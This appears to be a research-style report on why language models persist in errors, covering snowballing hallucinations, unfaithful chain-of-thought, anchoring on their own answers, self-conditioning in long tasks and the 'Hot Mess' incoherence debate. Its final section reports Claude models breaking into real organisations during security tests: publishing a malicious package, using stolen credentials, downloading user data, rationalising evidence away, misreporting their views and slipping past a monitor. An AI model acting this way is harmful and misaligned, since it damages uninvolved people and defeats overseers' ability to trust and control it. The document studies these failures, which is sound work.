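These gains have the same weakness as ordinary accuracy. Every SaliTrap item contains an impossible request, so telling a model to look for one can only help. Nobody checked whether the same instruction makes a model reject sensible requests. Li and colleagues could check this on CORE-100, where half the prompts have no constraint. They tested four models with three prompts, which asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could explain, and the gain was 0.04. Six of the estimates were negative. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the main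 resource or place was unavailable. This cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model now acted as if the constraint always applied.

The prompts had small effects partly because Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1 had little room to improve in ordinary accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4 had more room, but none of the prompts raised either model's accuracy by more than half a point. GPT-5.4 got more than half of the car wash type of question wrong, and these errors made up nearly all of its missed constraints, so a prompt that brought out the missing fact should have raised its accuracy by several points.

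But the format of CORE-100 may have made the prompts less effective. The first line of each answer had to be the choice, A or B, so a model without a hidden reasoning step would have to choose before doing what the prompt asked. The same order spoiled the answers in InterviewMate. On HOB, where models could answer freely, listing the conditions helped GPT-5.4. The share it got right in all ten tries rose from 71.8% to 82.4% for prompts with a constraint and from 58.9% to 70.9% for prompts without one. Greater caution alone would have raised the first figure and lowered the second. The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it lowered Llama 4 Scout's score on prompts with a constraint from 66.9% to 57.0%.

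Grading can also distort such comparisons. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers from CORE-100 whose correctness they already knew. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the right answer and the response. When they also gave it a description of the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the scenarios where the constraint no longer applied, which was much the same mistake as the models it was grading had made. This grading error may explain an earlier finding by Li, Krishnan and Padman that similar prompts made models apply absent constraints far more often. The effect almost disappears on CORE-100, where a simple program reads off the chosen letter.

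## Experiments on how models justify a mistaken course

Models that recommended walking to the car wash usually justified the choice with true but irrelevant remarks about fuel and the environment. An agent that makes a mistake early in a long task can produce pages of such reasoning, with each step consistent with the one before. Whether it abandons the mistake depends partly on how its earlier text affects what it writes later, which researchers can study by changing the earlier text.

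### Predicting from one's own mistakes

Whatever a model writes becomes part of the context for its next word. If it responds to a question q with an answer a and then gives reasons r, the probability of the whole response is

P(a, r | q) = P(a | q) × P(r | q, a)

The last factor is that the answer is already fixed and nothing in the context marks it as a guess. Suppose a model wrongly begins its reply to "Is 9677 a prime number?" with "No". People who write "No" there usually go on to give two divisors and hardly ever take the answer back, so the model can be more likely to continue with a false factorisation than with a retraction.

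*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any senator from a certain state attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working through the problem. ChatGPT was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 16.6%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is actually 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it said no.

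The researchers then took the false claims from the wrong answers and asked the same model about each one in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads to further mistakes that the model would not otherwise make. These rates may overstate what the models knew. Every claim in the check was false, so a model inclined to answer "no" would score well without recognising the errors. But GPT-4 asserted claims in one context that it denied in another, so the surrounding text evidently affected its answers.

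Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced their errors, to none on the senators, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. When GPT-4 still went wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time. In one case, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then planned a route on the flight that didn't exist. Reasoning first delays the commitment to an answer, but an error in the reasoning can have the same effect as committing early to a wrong answer. The leading models of 2026 normally reason before they answer, so the failure rates from 2023 are out of date, but the mechanism remains because models still build on their own text.

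A coherent justification is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model gives a coherent justification for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Seeing one would multiply the odds that the answer is right by 95/90, or about 1.06, which would raise a 50% chance to about 51%. Ten consistent steps add little evidence if they all depend on the first. Running a program or asking the question again from scratch is a much better check, because the result doesn't depend on what the model has already written.

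### Three readings of a bad justification

When a model defends a wrong answer, there are at least three possible explanations, which can produce identical text. The model may have made an honest error, in which the reasoning did lead to the answer but contained a factual error or a bad step. It may have rationalised, settling on the answer first and then producing reasons to fit. Or its stated reasoning may be what researchers call unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out or misdescribes whatever determined the answer.

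*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats rationalisation as a kind of inaccurate reporting. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts a chain of thought short after each sentence and asks the model for its answer. Once the answer stops changing, the remaining sentences probably had no part in producing it. But reasons given after a decision may still be the real ones. A person who knows at once that a sofa is too heavy to carry home can accurately explain why afterwards.

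A model that doesn't need its written reasoning to reach an answer isn't necessarily misreporting how it got there. The two problems also seem to arise on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning when they already had a strong belief about the answer, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak.

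### Reasons that leave out the cause

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that the wording of a prompt could bias a model's answers without the model mentioning this in its explanations. Later researchers repeated the test on reasoning models, typically by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option A, and looking at cases in which the hint changed the answer. Studies including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that these models often fail to mention the hint.

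Reasoning models still acknowledge such cues more often than ordinary ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. Even so, someone who relied on R1's reasoning to learn why it chose an answer would have missed the cue in about two cases out of five. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, however, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a cue. For instance, a cue might cause a model to look again at an option, and the model might then report accurately what it found.

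Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behaviour without them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and the same question with the films reversed. The correct answer to one question in each pair was yes, and to the other no. They collected ten responses to every question from each of 15 leading models of the time.

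Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no 198 times out of 200, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of these answers, it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Either argument might seem reasonable on its own, but they are inconsistent, because the first depends on comparing places on different continents.

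Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its wrong answers matched its general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.5%. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for reasoning had only two unfaithful pairs (0.04%). The better models were therefore rarely unfaithful on factual comparisons. But with a much larger allowance for reasoning, Claude had slightly more unfaithful pairs, because it made up reasons for a yes or no on some questions that it had previously, and more sensibly, declined to answer for lack of information.

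Some of these contradictions may be errors of recall rather than rationalisation, since a change in wording can affect which facts a model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model cited different facts for the two questions, such as two release dates for one film, but kept the same line of argument. In about 18% (the median across models), it cited the same facts and changed only the argument, as with the salt flat. Those cases are the study's best evidence of rationalisation because poor recall can't explain them.

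The researchers found a related problem in hard mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended thinking) was asked for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. It tried one example for n = 2, saw it fail, and wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n above 1. The final answer was right, but the model had done no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

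If a model has settled on an answer in advance, its internal state might show signs of this before it starts reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for such signs in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They called an answer motivated if the model chose the option suggested by a hint but had chosen another without the hint. They then trained a probe on the model's internal state to predict which answers would be motivated, excluding responses that mentioned the hint.

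The probe scored between 65% and 82% before the model had written any reasoning. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, so guessing gives 50%. Among answers that matched the hint, the early probe picked out the motivated ones about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the entire chain of thought. A probe applied after the reasoning did better. These results fit the claim that the models rationalised but don't prove it, because the probe may only detect that a model is unsure, and an unsure model is more likely to follow a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features their probes use.

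Hints changed answers much more often on a test of everyday knowledge than on algebra, where the calculation makes models harder to persuade. The strongest hint was an answer that the prompt presented as the model's own.

No one test separates all three readings, but several together can narrow them down.

| Test | Result to look for | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a claim separately (Zhang and colleagues) | The model rejects its own claim | The model did not simply lack the fact | Whether it had settled on the answer before reasoning |
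| Cut the reasoning short (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*) | The answer stays the same | The later reasons did not produce the answer | Whether those reasons are nevertheless accurate |
| Reverse the question (Arcuschin and colleagues) | Same answer and same facts, but a different argument | Rationalisation | When the model settled on the answer |
| Remove a hint (Mirtaheri and Belkin) | The answer changes, and the reasoning never mentioned the hint | An inaccurate report | Whether the written reasoning also mattered |

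If a model made an honest error, correcting the false claim that led to its answer and rerunning the model from that point should usually change the answer. If the model reaches the same conclusion through different reasoning, rationalisation is more likely. Anthropic has used reruns of this kind to study intrusions by its Claude models during security tests.

### Sticking with a first answer

Larger models are also strongly affected by seeing their "own" answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes a town has. After the first answer, a second prompt gave the model advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and let it reconsider. In half the conditions the prompt showed the model its first answer, and in the rest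 it replaced the answer with "xx". This can't be done with people, because they remember what they said, but a model has no memory of an answer that is no longer in its context.

Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. With its answer visible and no advice, the model never changed its answer. Showing the model its answer also raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave it no new information. The larger Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also tended to keep a visible answer.

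Part of the difference is noise, since a model that answers afresh will sometimes pick the other option by chance. But the difference nearly disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to another model of similar size: Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So the effect depends on the context presenting the answer as the model's own, not just on the answer being visible.

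In an easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. A model can evidently reverse a mistake presented as its own when the mistake is easy to check.

The same model also gave way too easily to criticism. Let c be its confidence in its first answer and r the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

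c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

With c = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the rule gives 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, a shift that large would lower its confidence to about 0.37, and the model would switch. Supporting advice moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

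This combination is a problem for agents. In a conversation, a user who objects can make a model abandon an answer, whether right or wrong. An agent working alone can see its own earlier statements and often has nobody to object, so little counters its tendency to stick with them unless a tool result contradicts them. However, Kumaran and colleagues asked short factual questions and did not test agents.

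It is also unclear why models behave this way. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace models' biases to three sources: the human writing they learn from, the design of the network, and post-training that rewards answers preferred by people who are biased themselves. People defend their earlier choices, so a model trained on their writing might well learn to do the same.

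If models had simply copied this from people, one might also expect them to show the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. The evidence is mixed. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, whatever the subject or the character the prompt gave the model. The measured effect was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most 0.019 in the others. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players choose one kind of sea animal and try to fill a net with it. People tend to keep a goal they should abandon, and most models differed from people in how firmly they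 kept their goals.

The zero effect in gpt-oss-120B doesn't contradict Kumaran and colleagues' finding. A prompt can mention money somebody has spent without containing anything the model itself has said or done. A model that ignores sunk costs in a story might therefore still stick to its own plan after 200 steps.

### Errors in the history of a long task

Long tasks are hard even for a model that rarely makes mistakes, as in the earlier example of a ten-step task. On the same assumptions, with accuracy p per step and no corrections, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has about

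H = ln s / ln p

steps. For an even chance of success, H is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that a small gain in accuracy, which might look disappointing on a test of short questions, can make a model useful for much longer jobs.

They also tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that needs almost no judgement. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 common words. It is then given words, one or more at a time, and must keep a running total of their values. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 57. Adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) brings it to −39. The model doesn't have to plan or know anything, since the prompt supplies the words and their values.

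All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in the main comparison, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, which counts in favour of scale. But accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on, although the steps got no harder. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall didn't come from counting an early mistake again at every later step.

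To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave models a record of earlier totals with a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at step 100. Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. A model that sees errors in its own earlier answers becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. One would expect this from a program trained to continue a text in the same manner.

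As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent has 40 steps left. With an error rate of 2% per step, it will make 0.8 further errors on average and has about a 45% chance of making none. If earlier mistakes have raised the rate to 10%, it will make four further errors on average and has about a 1.5% chance of making none.

Greater size solved only half of this problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at step 100 when the history was clean, but got worse as errors were added to it. Asking the Gemma models for a chain of thought didn't remove the effect. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason before answering did remove it, at least in the Qwen3 models, which stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

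Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the same vein. The set-up also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers. If the second explanation is right, the result is less reassuring for agents, which often have to look back at their earlier work. Limiting the history to the last few turns helped ordinary models too, but that works here only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Telling models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results. The Gemma models improved at first and then ran out of space, while the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.

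Keeping a running total is very different from everyday judgement, so Sinha and colleagues also read notes on failed runs from three agent tests. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The estimates are rough because an agent can repeat itself for other reasons, such as failing to find a better approach.

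The results are mixed for the strong form of the claim, that scale brings sound judgement in action. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so their problems start later. But once mistakes were in the context, post-training protected the models from their effects and size alone did not.

### Consistent error or scatter

All this might suggest that a failing model pursues the wrong course single-mindedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether that is what happens, or whether failures are mostly scatter, with a different result each time. They ran models on the same tasks many times and split the error into two parts:

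error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which does not. Incoherence is defined as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have nothing in common.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

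This is harder to interpret than it sounds because of how incoherence is defined. In the programming tasks, a model's code either passes or fails each unit test. If it passes a test in a share m of its attempts, the squared bias is (1 − m)², the variance is m(1 − m), and the total error is 1 − m. Incoherence on that test, the variance divided by the total error, is therefore m. A model that passes one time in ten scores 0.1, and a model that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9, though the variance is 0.09 in both cases. The better model scores as more incoherent only because its total error is smaller. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, makes the same general objection and adds that a broken model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent by this measure.

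Another objection in the critique is that the paper assumes away models that deceive people in pursuit of a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so it would show up as bias. That is fair by the paper's definition, but tests would detect the bias only if they included situations in which the model would act on the goal.

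The arithmetic weakens the finding about length less than the finding about size. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, which could explain the pattern, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open. But Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The two groups had similar scores, and the longer attempts were clearly more incoherent. Even so, the incoherence may cause the extra length, since an attempt that has gone astray may take longer as a result.

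An agent's mistakes can scatter between attempts even if it is stubborn within each one. Over ten runs, for example, an agent might misread an ambiguous instruction in ten different ways and defend each reading to the end of the run. Hägele and colleagues' measure would count this as scatter, even though the agent held on to its mistake in every run. Self-conditioning could produce this pattern, since a chance slip early in a run makes later slips more likely. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another online response, likewise argues that incoherence lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

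*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) examines commitment within a run more directly. It describes agents that settle on one interpretation early and keep to it, so that the run looks coherent "around the first reading, right or wrong". To measure this, the researchers run an agent several times on the same input and compare the network's internal states at a given step. If the states are similar, they infer that the agent has settled. This method would detect an agent that settles on the same reading every time, but it would miss commitment in the ten runs just described, because their internal states would presumably differ.

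Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. Averaging several answers therefore works well against a mistake that a model makes only sometimes, even if the model persistently justifies the mistake whenever it makes it, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Each attempt also needs a fresh start, which is impossible once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

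## Four intrusions by Claude models during security tests

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that four of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each model had worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run and had written out its reasoning. The records are probably the fullest public account of how capable agents reason while following a wrong course of action.

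All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The tester invents a company, hides a piece of secret information (the flag) on one of its machines, and asks the model to break in and find it. Breaking in is therefore the assignment, and what matters is where the model does it. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access but didn't say which systems belonged to the exercise. A configuration mistake in the test environment, which Anthropic's partner Irregular had built, left the internet connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company noticed until July. (OpenAI, Google and Meta had similar incidents, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions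 in nine of 43 runs.)

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it took the outside systems for | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan for getting the flag needed a public software repository | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | A sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
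| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke its target by accident and couldn't quit | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

Mythos 5 went furthest in pursuing its goal. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security companies that check new software. The model used credentials from one of these systems to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Hakan (2026) describes in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, how an outsider had independently identified the package. Opus 4.7 downloaded users' data and deleted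 an account, and an early version of Opus 4.6 read one person's private information.

### From false belief to biased reasoning

In its first explanation, on 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, a model's own aims or conduct depart from what its developers intend. Anthropic said the models had been wrong about their surroundings, "arguably reasonably", because their prompts ruled out internet access. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped by itself. But it criticised Mythos 5 for going to lengths at which a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer a test.

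A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one, as preliminary findings. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, confirmed both.

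The explanation changed mainly because the first one relied on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation, and the investigators assumed it believed this. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. It has since questioned the models at many points in the recorded runs, rerun them with parts of the record edited, and examined their internal states. Most of this work concerns the first three incidents. The fourth was found only in August, because the original search of about 141,000 runs had missed a set of runs with internet access.

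### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 came close early on to recognising that it was on the real internet. At action 81 of 1,881, it commented on the repository's defences against automated sign-ups: "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. One reason was that it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although these organisations were genuine. Another was that the systems gave the year as 2026. That may well seem odd to a model whose training text ends earlier, but the usual explanation is that time has passed since then.

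The model then took hundreds of actions trying to get an email account and a phone number to register with, and looked for money to pay for the number. It considered whether the simulation's payment service had a button for fake payments. When security companies' scanners installed its package, the model mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing each tool result from the run, on its own, to a separate instance of Mythos 5 and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the results to be probably real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled new evidence as real only three times, about 1% of all actions. Its reasoning treated the results as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address the question in 27%.

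The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original run because the separate instances had to answer a question that Mythos 5 could ignore. But even excluding the cases it ignored, Mythos 5 labelled only 1.5% of the remaining evidence as real (1.1 / (1.1 + 72)).

The original run also included a statement that there was no internet access, which the separate instances lacked, and it was reasonable to give this some weight. Suppose the statement made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each later clue was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent clues would then multiply the odds in favour of the real internet by 2⁷ = 128, enough to outweigh the statement. The clues were not independent, since a thorough imitation would reproduce many of them at once, so it should have taken more than seven. But there were hundreds in the run,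 and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet.

The model also became less likely to acknowledge the danger as the run went on. Anthropic cut off the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400.

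The model may have kept its conclusion because its own earlier text was still in the context. When a run becomes too long for the context, the software replaces older text with a summary. After the second replacement, the rate of acknowledgement jumped to about 40%, as expected if the old text had been responsible. But the rate had fallen after the first replacement, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

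Answers to such questions are fragile evidence because they depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic found that the model often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to a direct question about the internet. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question included a promise to keep the answer private. It was also slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action than after other actions (13% against 17%), but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

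Mythos 5's answers also contradicted each other. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Across all such exchanges, it withdrew its admission that the target might be real 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must have misreported its view, though Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

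Mythos 5's reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead another AI. Anthropic gave the record to a monitoring system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning behind them, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

### Changing its words and changing its actions

If Mythos 5 had acted only because it believed the systems were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it stop. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a record, often after editing what it has just seen. The investigators reran Mythos 5 from one point where it was still exploring and another where it was about to commit to the package, adding signs either that the systems were real or that they were fake.

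At the second point, signs of reality made the model more likely to say that its target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%, but had no clear effect on what it did. It took the next step in its plan in about 45% of reruns, whichever signs it saw. At the earlier point, it went outside its test environment in 74% to 89% of reruns, and the evidence again had no clear effect. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real repository or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

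Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was real changed what Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic added a line to a tool result saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued to the upload by its original route, though in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Whether its victims were real evidently mattered to Mythos 5, but it treated any uncertainty as permission to continue.

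In a second experiment, Anthropic tested whether the model was continuing mainly because it had already started. The investigators inserted a message reminding it that it must not interact with any systems except those named in its task. They varied how many of the model's own turns came between this message and the next action.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
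| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was at the very end of the context, but only 40% of the time three turns later. The first turn accounted for 35 points of that drop, and the next two together accounted for the other 15. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model.

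There are at least two possible explanations. The model may give more weight to recent text, in which case any three turns would weaken the reminder. Or the content of these turns may matter, because they show the model disregarding the reminder, and later text tends to continue the pattern. The second explanation fits earlier findings that models stick to answers presented as their own and repeat errors in their own history. Inserting three turns of unrelated work would help distinguish the two, but Anthropic doesn't report such a test. Under either explanation, an instruction given to an agent once at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end.

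Resampling has its own limits. Many reruns start from a context that already contains misconduct, and a model may be more likely to continue misconduct than to start it. In the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the tool results, which may not have been realistic. AI graders then classified what each rerun had done, and people could check only some of their decisions. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions similarly.

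The evidence from inside the network is weaker still. One tool describes in plain English what the network is representing at a given moment. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the descriptions referred to a real environment. A second tool measures how closely the internal state resembles the state that usually precedes a certain word. Words such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions while the model was calling its environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. Both results could indicate unspoken doubt, but the first tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, and the second tool detects only single words.

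The first tool also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing. This description may be less incriminating than it sounds, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the tool may only have summarised the text.

### The research model, which stopped

The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 and examined more carefully whether the internet it had found was real, using roughly 50,000 tokens on the question after its target disappeared. The evidence was mixed. For example, security certificates matched the genuine ones, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. Later it mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, tried to get into several and succeeded with one.

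Separate instances of this model judged that 66% of the evidence from that deliberation pointed to the real internet. During the run, the model had read 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. The gap is much smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because Anthropic looked only at a stretch in which the model was considering the question. When Anthropic replayed the stretch, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so the error was not a one-off. The model also admitted bias more readily than Mythos 5. Every time Anthropic asked whether its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and called the environment real.

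Near the end, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped. In July this looked like evidence that more advanced models behave better. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. It never backed off when the company name was fictitious, and it always did when the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

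A chance of 5.5% per ten actions can be reassuring or not, depending on how the chances combine. If each stretch of ten actions is independent of the others, the chance of having stopped after n stretches is

1 − 0.945ⁿ

This passes one half after about 13 stretches, or 130 actions, so the model would probably stop eventually, though it could do considerable damage first. But if whatever keeps it going in one stretch also keeps it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

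Letting the model stop made far more difference. In another set of reruns, the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why the environment was broken. It gave up within four turns every time in reruns that started when it found its target gone, and within ten turns 40% of the time in reruns that started during its deliberation about reality. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its impossible task when it broke its target, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times before the end. So at least two of these models could tell that the task had gone wrong, but what they did next depended heavily on whether they could stop.

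Even so, being unable to quit a job doesn't entitle a person to break into a neighbour's house. When Anthropic showed the research model only unmistakable evidence that its targets were real, the model left them alone but always went looking for simulated ones. In such a search, it may eventually find a real system that it can rationalize treating as fake.

### Claude Opus 4.7, which never asked for permission

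Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After about 1,800 actions on its proper target without finding the flag, it discovered the real company with the similar name. It wrote that this was a real website with real users, and attacked it anyway. In follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It usually theorised that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company, since the site was reachable from the exercise.

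That guess is not absurd, but the model rarely examined it. In reruns from key moments, the model considered in its reasoning whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. Yet when Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it had none. As with the car wash, one pointed question got the model to use a fact it already had.

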